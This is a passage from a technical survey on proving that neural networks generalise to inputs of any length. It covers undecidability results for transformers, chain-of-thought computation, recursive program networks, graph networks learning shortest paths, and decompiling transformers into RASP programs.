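|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the highest-scoring positions, with precision that grows with length | Position numbers and their running sums | No | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Average over all positions, two layers | None | No | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |
| Exact average over earlier positions, two layers | Order only | No | Yang and colleagues |
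| Value at one highest-scoring position | Order only | Yes, EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Average with a fixed number of bits | Encodings that repeat | Yes, in NEXP | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |

The result in the second row also relies on Hilbert's tenth problem, but these networks can multiply counts without using order. For example, an input with two a's, three b's and an end marker has six positions. The first layer computes the proportion of a's, 2/6. The network keeps this number at the three b's and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. The second layer averages these values and gets (3 × 2/6)/6 = 6/36, which is 2 × 3 divided by the square of the number of positions. Two layers are enough because any polynomial equation can be turned into a system of quadratic ones. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues also show that the undecidability result does not hold for one layer.

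The proof for the last row resembles a cutoff proof. Any long enough accepted string contains a stretch that can be deleted without changing the output. The length of this stretch is a multiple of the period of the position encodings, so all later letters keep the same encodings. The shortest accepted string is therefore at most exponentially long in the size of the network.

The networks that Bergsträßer and colleagues study have a computable length bound, but it can be enormous. Their construction uses a string that lists a table with 2ⁿ columns row by row and labels each cell with its column number in binary. An attention head can find the most recent cell with the same label, which is the cell directly above, and the network then checks that the two cells fit together.

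A network whose size is polynomial in n can use such a table to check a computation that counts through every number with 2ⁿ binary digits. The shortest string the network accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) letters. For n = 10, this lower bound has 309 decimal digits.

### Particular networks and finite contexts

The undecidability result rules out a computable bound for the whole class, but a particular network can still have a provable one. For example, Yang and colleagues prove an exponential length bound for C-RASP programs that add counts but never subtract them. Such programs can only check whether counts reach fixed thresholds. If someone could show that a trained network and its target both work this way, the bound would apply to them, even if the architecture also allows exact comparisons.

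A deployed model also has finite precision and can read only a limited number of tokens. This limit is a length bound, since two models that agree on every input within it never disagree in use. However, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of a million, the number of possible inputs has about 4.7 million digits, which is too many to check one by one.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show that, for a sufficiently expressive class of encoders, deciding whether a network accepts any input of at most n letters is hard in the worst case, even for algorithms that don't try every input. The problem is NP-complete if we measure the running time against n, and NEXP-complete if we measure it against the number of digits in n.

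### Models that write intermediate steps

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can serve as memory. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) uses this memory to simulate counter machines. If some tokens stand for "add one" and others for "subtract one", a counter's value is the difference between their counts.

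Jiang and colleagues prove that C-RASP programs with a chain of thought can carry out any computation on inputs made of a single repeated letter, so these programs have no computable length bound even for such simple inputs. Comparing two of them on even one input may never finish, because a program's chain of thought can go on forever.

With larger alphabets, these programs cannot even recognise palindromes, which read the same in both directions. Jiang and colleagues show that relative positional encodings, which depend on the distance between two tokens, can restore full computing power.

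*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) finds a stricter limit for standard positional encodings and a fixed alphabet. If a C-RASP program of this kind can generate the chain of thought for a yes-or-no task, the task belongs to TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. This is compatible with the result for a single repeated letter, because TC⁰ allows a different circuit for each input length. A one-letter alphabet has only one string of each length, so the circuit for that length can have the answer built in.

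A vocabulary that grows with the problem removes this limit. Kraus and colleagues give each cell of a Turing machine's tape its own "signpost" token, and record both the old and the new symbol whenever a cell changes. The model can then recover a cell's current symbol by counting its changes. For example, a cell that started at 0 and has changed from 0 to 1 three times and from 1 to 0 twice must now contain 1.

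With this format, an idealised learner eventually generalises to longer runs of any Turing machine, but the theorem does not give the required length of the training examples. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch with ordinary chains of thought failed to generalise to longer problems when determining whether a count is even, evaluating logical formulas or tracking a series of rearrangements. Signposts and records of changes could improve their performance on longer problems.

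## Networks trained to follow a program that a finite check can cover

Even when a class of networks has no computable length bound, it may be possible to prove that a particular trained network is correct at every input size. Researchers have done this for a few small networks by restricting each one so that large inputs only repeat situations found in small inputs, then comparing the network with a known algorithm in those situations.

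### A network that calls itself

Cai, Shin and Song (2017) gave what they describe as the first such proofs in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*. They used an existing design called the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which the network chooses the steps of a program instead of computing the answer directly. At each step, the network receives the name of the current subprogram and a few observations, such as the digits its pointers mark. It then chooses an action, such as writing a digit, moving a pointer or calling another subprogram, and ordinary code carries out the action.

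The network also has a memory, a list of numbers that changes at every step. If it adds two long numbers in a single loop, its memory at the thousandth column can depend on every earlier column, so no set of shorter sums covers that case.

Cai and colleagues avoided this with *recursion*, in which a program calls itself on a smaller part of the problem. The interpreter already cleared the network's memory at the start of every call, so they only had to change the training examples. To add 109 and 101, the network now works like this:

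1. In the right-hand column, 9 + 1 = 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1.
2. It moves its pointers one column to the left.
3. It calls the addition program again, which starts with an empty memory and treats the remaining columns as a new problem.

Each call lasts a fixed number of steps and involves only two neighbouring columns, so there are finitely many situations to check. A situation is everything the network has received as input since the current call began. If the network outputs the right action in every situation, it adds numbers of any length correctly. The proof is by induction on time. If every action so far has been right, the next situation also occurs in a correct run, so it is among those checked and the next action is right too.

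For addition, 20,181 sums cover every situation, assuming the two numbers have equally many digits and no leading zeros. A direct count gives the same total. Two full columns contain four digits, with or without an incoming carry, which gives 10⁴ × 2 = 20,000 combinations. The leftmost column adds 100 combinations without an incoming carry. It adds only 81 with one, because a carry can only come in when the numbers have several digits, and such numbers cannot start with 0. The network passed all 20,181 checks after training on 200 sums of at most three digits.

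Cai and colleagues did the same for two sorting algorithms and for topological sort, which orders the nodes of a directed graph so that every arrow points forward.

| Task | Training examples | Verification set | Results without recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200 | 20,181 sums | Correct in all tests, up to 5,000 digits |
| Bubble sort | 3 | 1 array of 10 elements | 6.7% correct at length 8, 0% at length 9 |
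| Topological sort | 6 | 73 graphs | Correct in all tests, up to 120 nodes |
| Quicksort | 4 | 1 array of 10 elements | 30% correct at length 20, 0% at length 70 |

For addition and topological sort, the networks without recursion also passed every test, but their memory could cause an error on some longer input, so the method cannot verify them.

One array is enough to verify each sorting network because the network receives only the result of a comparison and a few facts about its pointers and the state of the run, not the numbers themselves. A single well-chosen array produces every combination of these inputs that can occur. In an earlier version of bubble sort, the network took the numbers as input, which made the set of possible inputs much larger.

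The method requires a record of every step for training, and a correct program from which to work out the possible situations. Small design choices can make this harder. An earlier version of quicksort did equally well in tests, but Cai and colleagues changed it because its situations were so hard to work out. If the observations were images or speech, there could be infinitely many situations, and this check would not work.

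### Shortest paths from a few small graphs

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved a guarantee for networks that learn from final answers, without a record of the steps. The networks learn the *Bellman-Ford algorithm*, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node of a graph. The source starts with distance 0 and every other node with a very large number. In each step, every node v updates its distance:

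new distance of v = minimum of (distance of u + length of the edge from u to v)

The minimum is over v itself and all its neighbours u, with an edge of length 0 from v to itself. Suppose the source has an edge of length 4 to A and an edge of length 1 to B, and the edge between A and B has length 2. A's distance is 4 after one step and 3 after two, because the route through B is shorter. After K steps, each node's distance is the length of the shortest route from the source with at most K edges.

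The graph network has a similar structure. In each layer, one small network processes each neighbour's value and edge length, the node takes the minimum of the results, and a second small network computes the node's new value. With suitable weights, the graph network is identical to Bellman-Ford, but other weights could give the right answers on the training graphs and wrong ones elsewhere. Locality doesn't rule out such weights, because a node can have any number of neighbours.

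For a version with one layer and five weights, eight test graphs are enough. Each is a path with one or two edges. If ε < 1 and the network's error is below ε/20 at every node of these graphs, then on every graph its output is between (1 − ε)x − ε and (1 + ε)x + ε, where x is the correct distance after one step.

Larger networks have many more ways to fit the same graphs, so Nerem and colleagues add a penalty for complexity. Training minimizes a *loss*, which in the theorem is

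average error on the training graphs + η × number of non-zero weights

Let the network have L layers, with L at least K, and let each of the small networks inside it have m layers. Let M be the number of nodes in the training graphs that the source has reached. The training set must include a particular collection of small graphs, mostly paths with K + 1 edges. The theorem applies if the loss is within ε of its lowest possible value and

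0 < ε < η < 1 / (2M(mL + mK + K))

Then on every graph with non-negative edge lengths, the output h at every node satisfies

(1 − Mε)x ≤ h ≤ (1 + Mε)x

where x is the correct distance after K steps. The starting value for unreached nodes must be larger than the sum of all the edge lengths.

The proof starts by counting weights. A network can implement K steps of Bellman-Ford exactly with mL + mK + K non-zero weights, and no network can fit the training graphs well with fewer. Using fewer would increase the error by more than it reduced the penalty. An extra weight would add η to the loss, which is more than the permitted ε. The network must therefore have exactly this number of non-zero weights, and they must be arranged so that its calculation reduces to K updates of the form

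new value = μ × minimum of (old value + ν × edge length)

The values of μ and ν can differ between updates, but the small training graphs force them to combine into nearly the same calculation as Bellman-Ford.

For K = L = m = 2, the required number of weights is 10, so Mε must be less than 1/20. The theorem therefore guarantees distances within 5% of the correct ones whenever it applies to a network of this shape. Anyone can check the condition after training, because the lowest possible loss is known to be η(mL + mK + K).

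In the experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced the number of non-zero weights with the sum of the weights' absolute values, because the usual training methods need a penalty that changes gradually as the weights change. They trained a two-layer network for K = 2 and report that its loss satisfied the theorem's condition. The table compares its error on random graphs with that of a network trained without the penalty. To compute six steps, they ran each network three times in a row.

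| Nodes | Two steps, with penalty | Two steps, no penalty | Six steps, with penalty | Six steps, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0202 | 0.0022 | 0.0617 |
| 500 | 0.0036 | 0.0242 | 0.0029 | 0.0881 |
| 1,000 | 0.0035 | 0.0183 | 0.0041 | 0.0951 |

The theorem covers graphs of any size but only a fixed number of steps. Finding longer routes requires running the network repeatedly, which can increase the error bound. If each run can be off by 1%, the upper bound after 100 runs is 2.7 times the true distance, although the errors in the experiment stayed small.

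### Which other algorithms have such training sets

In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) reduced the training set for K steps of Bellman-Ford to K + 1 paths and proved the result for a penalty that ordinary training can minimize directly. However, the network must have exactly K layers, and the edge lengths in the training graphs grow exponentially with K.

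They also proved a more general theorem for algorithms whose output changes gradually with the input. Suppose that neither the algorithm's output nor the network's can change by more than twice the distance between two inputs, that every possible input is within 0.01 of some training example, and that the network's error on each training example is at most 0.01. Moving from any input to the nearest training example changes each of the two outputs by at most 0.02, so the network's error on that input is at most 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.05.

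Graphs of unlimited size can meet these conditions if the distance between graphs is suitably defined and the network combines the values of each node's neighbours by taking their average, minimum or maximum. Wittig and colleagues apply the theorem to a version of PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, and to some problems that reduce to finding shortest paths.

The theorem does not cover networks in which each node adds up its neighbours' values, because these networks can count neighbours. A node can have any number of neighbours, and no finite set of examples is close to every possible number. For most algorithms, the theorem also proves only that a suitable training set exists, and finding one may take a lot of computation. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach a low enough loss.

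### A finite table of transitions

The shortest-path guarantees allow small numerical errors. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, obtained exact guarantees by placing three restrictions on a graph network:

- After every step, each node and each edge must be in one of finitely many states.
- Each node receives a message from only one neighbour, the one with the highest attention score.
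- Numbers such as edge lengths stay outside the network. They can only break ties between neighbours, and the network can tell ordinary code to keep, move, add or increment them.

A node's next state then depends only on a few current states and one message, and that message depends only on states. The trained network is in effect a transition table, like the template of a parameterized system, and a person can check every entry.

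Breadth-first search is a simple example. It explores a graph outward from a starting node and gives each newly reached node a parent, the lowest-numbered neighbour already reached. In a simplified version, each node is either "reached" or "unreached", so there are four combinations of a node's state and the state of the neighbour whose message it receives. A reached node must stay reached, and an unreached one must become reached exactly when that neighbour is reached. The check must also confirm that reached neighbours always have priority over unreached ones, and that the lower number breaks ties. None of these conditions depends on the number of nodes or neighbours.

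Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks in this way and concluded that the networks carry out the intended algorithms on graphs of any size. The tasks included breadth-first search, depth-first search and two standard algorithms for shortest paths and spanning trees. The networks trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and made no errors in tests on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. On the shortest-path task with 1,600 nodes, an earlier design, the Pointer Graph Network, gave the right answer for 84.5% of the nodes but never for every node in a graph.

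Training on each task took less than an hour on one graphics processor, but it needed *hints*, records of the algorithm's intermediate states. Without hints, none of the networks trained on breadth-first search achieved a perfect score even on the validation graphs. The best ones used their k states to record a node's distance from the start and went wrong at distances greater than k, so their fault, like the climbing template's, showed up only in large enough instances.

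The restrictions also limit what a network can compute. For example, a node that receives only one message cannot average its neighbours' values in a single step.

### Recovering a program from a trained transformer

In all these cases, the researchers imposed the structure before training. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) instead looked for structure in transformers trained in the ordinary way. RASP is a family of programming languages, including C-RASP, for describing what transformers compute.

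Their method first translates the whole transformer into a program. The translation is exact if each *layer normalization*, a step that rescales the numbers at a position according to how spread out they are, can be replaced with a fixed linear operation. The program can be very long. A four-layer transformer for finding the most frequent letter in a string became 16,201,616 lines.

The method then removes every part that has little effect on the output and replaces the remaining operations with simple standard ones where possible. The four-layer transformer's program shrank to three lines, which count each letter and choose the most frequent one. A one-layer transformer for the same task gave an equivalent program.

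Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90% of random strings, the program matched the transformer's predictions at every position scored in training. Successful programs matched on 95% of strings on average.

| Tasks | Number | Transformer worked on longer strings | Decompilation succeeded |
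|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

Among the main models for each task, decompilation succeeded only where the transformer also worked on longer strings. This supports the idea that such transformers often use simple programs. However, when Huang and colleagues trained ten more transformers for one of the algorithmic tasks, decompilation succeeded on two of them even though none of the ten did well on the longest strings.

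### Whether a bound for the program applies to the network

A length bound for an extracted program does not automatically apply to the transformer it came from, because a cutoff proof needs the two to agree exactly. Huang and colleagues' programs are good explanations of how the transformers work, but a program that matches a transformer on 95% of random strings can still disagree with it on one in twenty, and may disagree more often on unusual or longer strings.

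The program for brackets nested at most four deep compares the number of opening brackets, #a, with the number of closing brackets, #b. It allows another a if #a − #b is less than 4, a b if #a is greater than #b, and the end of the string if the counts are equal. These rules are correct at every length, but the transformer made at least one wrong prediction on 1.7% of the strings with 101 to 150 symbols. If the transformer rounds inside attention, it must eventually disagree with the program as strings get longer, because such a network cannot compare these counts exactly at every length.

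The exact translation avoids the first problem, since a bound for a program that always agrees with the transformer is also a bound for the transformer. But that program may have millions of lines, and nobody has a general way to compute a bound for it. Huang and colleagues prove that one class of their programs, with rounded results and no information about position, can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP, which has no computable length bound. A person may be able to prove a bound for a three-line program by hand. Applying that bound to the transformer would also require a proof that the removed parts never change the transformer's answer, at any length.

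### How much depends on the imposed structure

These results do not show that ordinary training produces networks with cutoffs, because most of each proof depends on structure that people added. Cai and colleagues' interpreter clears the network's memory, and ordinary code moves the pointers. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova report that without the restriction to finitely many states, their network does no better than earlier designs. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021), a paper from DeepMind, states that neural networks cannot guarantee correct results even for sorting. Four years earlier, Cai and colleagues had verified a neural network that sorts, but only by adding restrictions that most networks lack.

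The researchers also started with the algorithm they wanted the network to learn. The finite checks show that the network follows this algorithm, exactly or approximately, and the algorithm's proof covers every size. These checks therefore need a known target, as do the length bounds for fixed-precision transformers.

One answer is to build more of the structure into general architectures. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained a single network to carry out all of their algorithms, again without errors in the tests, so the restrictions do not require a separate network for each task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work that restricts a transformer's weights during training to those that correspond to a valid RASP program. This makes the network readable, but Rodionov and Prokhorenkova point out that the resulting programs are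 not designed to work at every input size. A cutoff requires restrictions chosen to produce programs that work at every size.

The other answer is to find the structure after training. Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to describe a whole language model, because the training data are so varied. They think it more plausible that such models contain small programs for particular tasks. For instance, researchers have found *induction heads* in real language models. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it, as one of the extracted programs does. Even a proof that such a part works at every length would not verify the model's answer, because other parts of the model can override that part's output.
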